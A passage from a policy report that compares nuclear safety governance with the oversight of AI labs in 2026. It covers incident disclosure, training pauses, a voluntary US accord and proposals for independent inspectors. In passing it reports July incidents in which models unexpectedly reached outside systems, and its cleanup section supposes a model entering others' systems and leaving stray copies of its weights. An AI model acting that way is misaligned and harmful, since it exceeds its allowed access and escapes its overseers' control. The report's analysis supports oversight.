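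Both companies disclosed the July cases within weeks of discovering them. The Soviet government took almost 32 years to admit the Kyshtym explosion, and the American government took more than 35 to release the records of the Green Run. But the comparison is too favorable to the companies, because the victim of a break-in can report it, while nobody outside could have reported a failure that stayed inside a laboratory. Anthropic searched for cases of its own only after OpenAI had published one, which also shows the value of disclosure.

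OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

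The companies' pauses are evidence against Aschenbrenner's fear that they would simply race, and most weapons plants did less after a near miss. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart, as the Energy Department does at its own sites. A few months of incidents also can't establish an accident rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

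### US policy in December 2026

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In late September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

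On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The visa incident prompted its first action. By mid-October it had adopted a charter, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and had told companies to report incidents. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), its first phase will last about four months, which would put its end in February 2027.

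The Justice Department created a task force in November to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal groups and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its job is to prevent misuse by outsiders, so it doesn't cover accidents with AI companies' own models.

On December 3, the accord's signatories agreed with officials to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to announce controls meant to keep models from unexpectedly reaching outside systems, as had happened in July. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same January date.

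An auditor under this accord has less independence than either nuclear-style board:

| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Act of Congress | Voluntary agreement |
| Who chooses them | The president, with the Senate's consent | Probably the same | The company |
| Access | Guaranteed by law, disputed in practice | The same as contractors on site | What the company agrees to |
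| Power to stop work | None | Yes | Only if the company agrees |

### What a state-run AI project would need

The nuclear record most strongly supports giving a state-run AI project outside inspectors it can't turn away. At the SL-1 reactor, the operators and the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the faults, but nobody outside could order a shutdown. At Rocky Flats, an outside chemist's soil samples revealed the plant's largest known release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors closed for years, so a federal regulator can control another federal agency if the law lets it. Naval Reactors is the main counterexample, because it approves its own designs and has an excellent safety record, but no other program examined here has matched it.

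For a state-run AI project, the law would have to settle in advance how much access inspectors get, which the Energy Department and its outside adviser still argue about. It should let the inspectors decide what they need to see, including drafts and internal objections, and should keep their access in force when seats on their board are empty. Inspectors can hold security clearances, as those at the weapons sites already do, so secrecy is no reason to exclude them.

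**Incident disclosure.** Before Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, warnings failed to reach people running similar equipment, and both failures resulted in a destroyed core. The first happened in a secret ministry and the second in a private company, so a state-run AI project would need a formal duty to warn other developers, including private competitors. Warning foreign developers would be harder. One of the studies in Hatz's review found that countries sharing complex nuclear safety technology needed a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets.

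The project should also define a reportable incident before one occurs. Otherwise it could narrow the definition after a bad year. The evidence that public disclosure prevents accidents is weaker, but public pressure to clean up Hanford and Oak Ridge grew only after the records were released.

Only the US naval reactor program provides good evidence for having one accountable head with a long term. Rickover and his successors stayed long enough to face the consequences of their decisions, whereas nobody was clearly responsible for checking SL-1's safety. But Lavrentiy Beria also had sweeping authority over the Soviet nuclear program, and during that time Mayak poured its waste into the Techa River. A powerful head seems to help only when that person wants to hear bad news and someone independent can check the work. An eight-year term might also be too long for AI, because the director's technical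 knowledge could be out of date within two or three years.

A law creating a state-run AI project could set cleanup duties in advance. The Energy Department's $538.6 billion cleanup liability is an example of what can happen when the officials who choose cheap disposal never have to pay for it. By contrast, the NRC makes owners of commercial reactors set aside money for dismantling them, and several owners have used that money to finish dismantling theirs. The AI law could require a similar fund. It could also waive from the start the kind of immunity that shielded the department from state fines over hazardous waste until 1992.

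For AI, cleanup would mean warning and compensating the owners of any system that a model had entered, repairing the damage and hunting for stray copies of the model. Workers can dig up contaminated soil, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them, so the money for that kind of accident would have to go into security beforehand.
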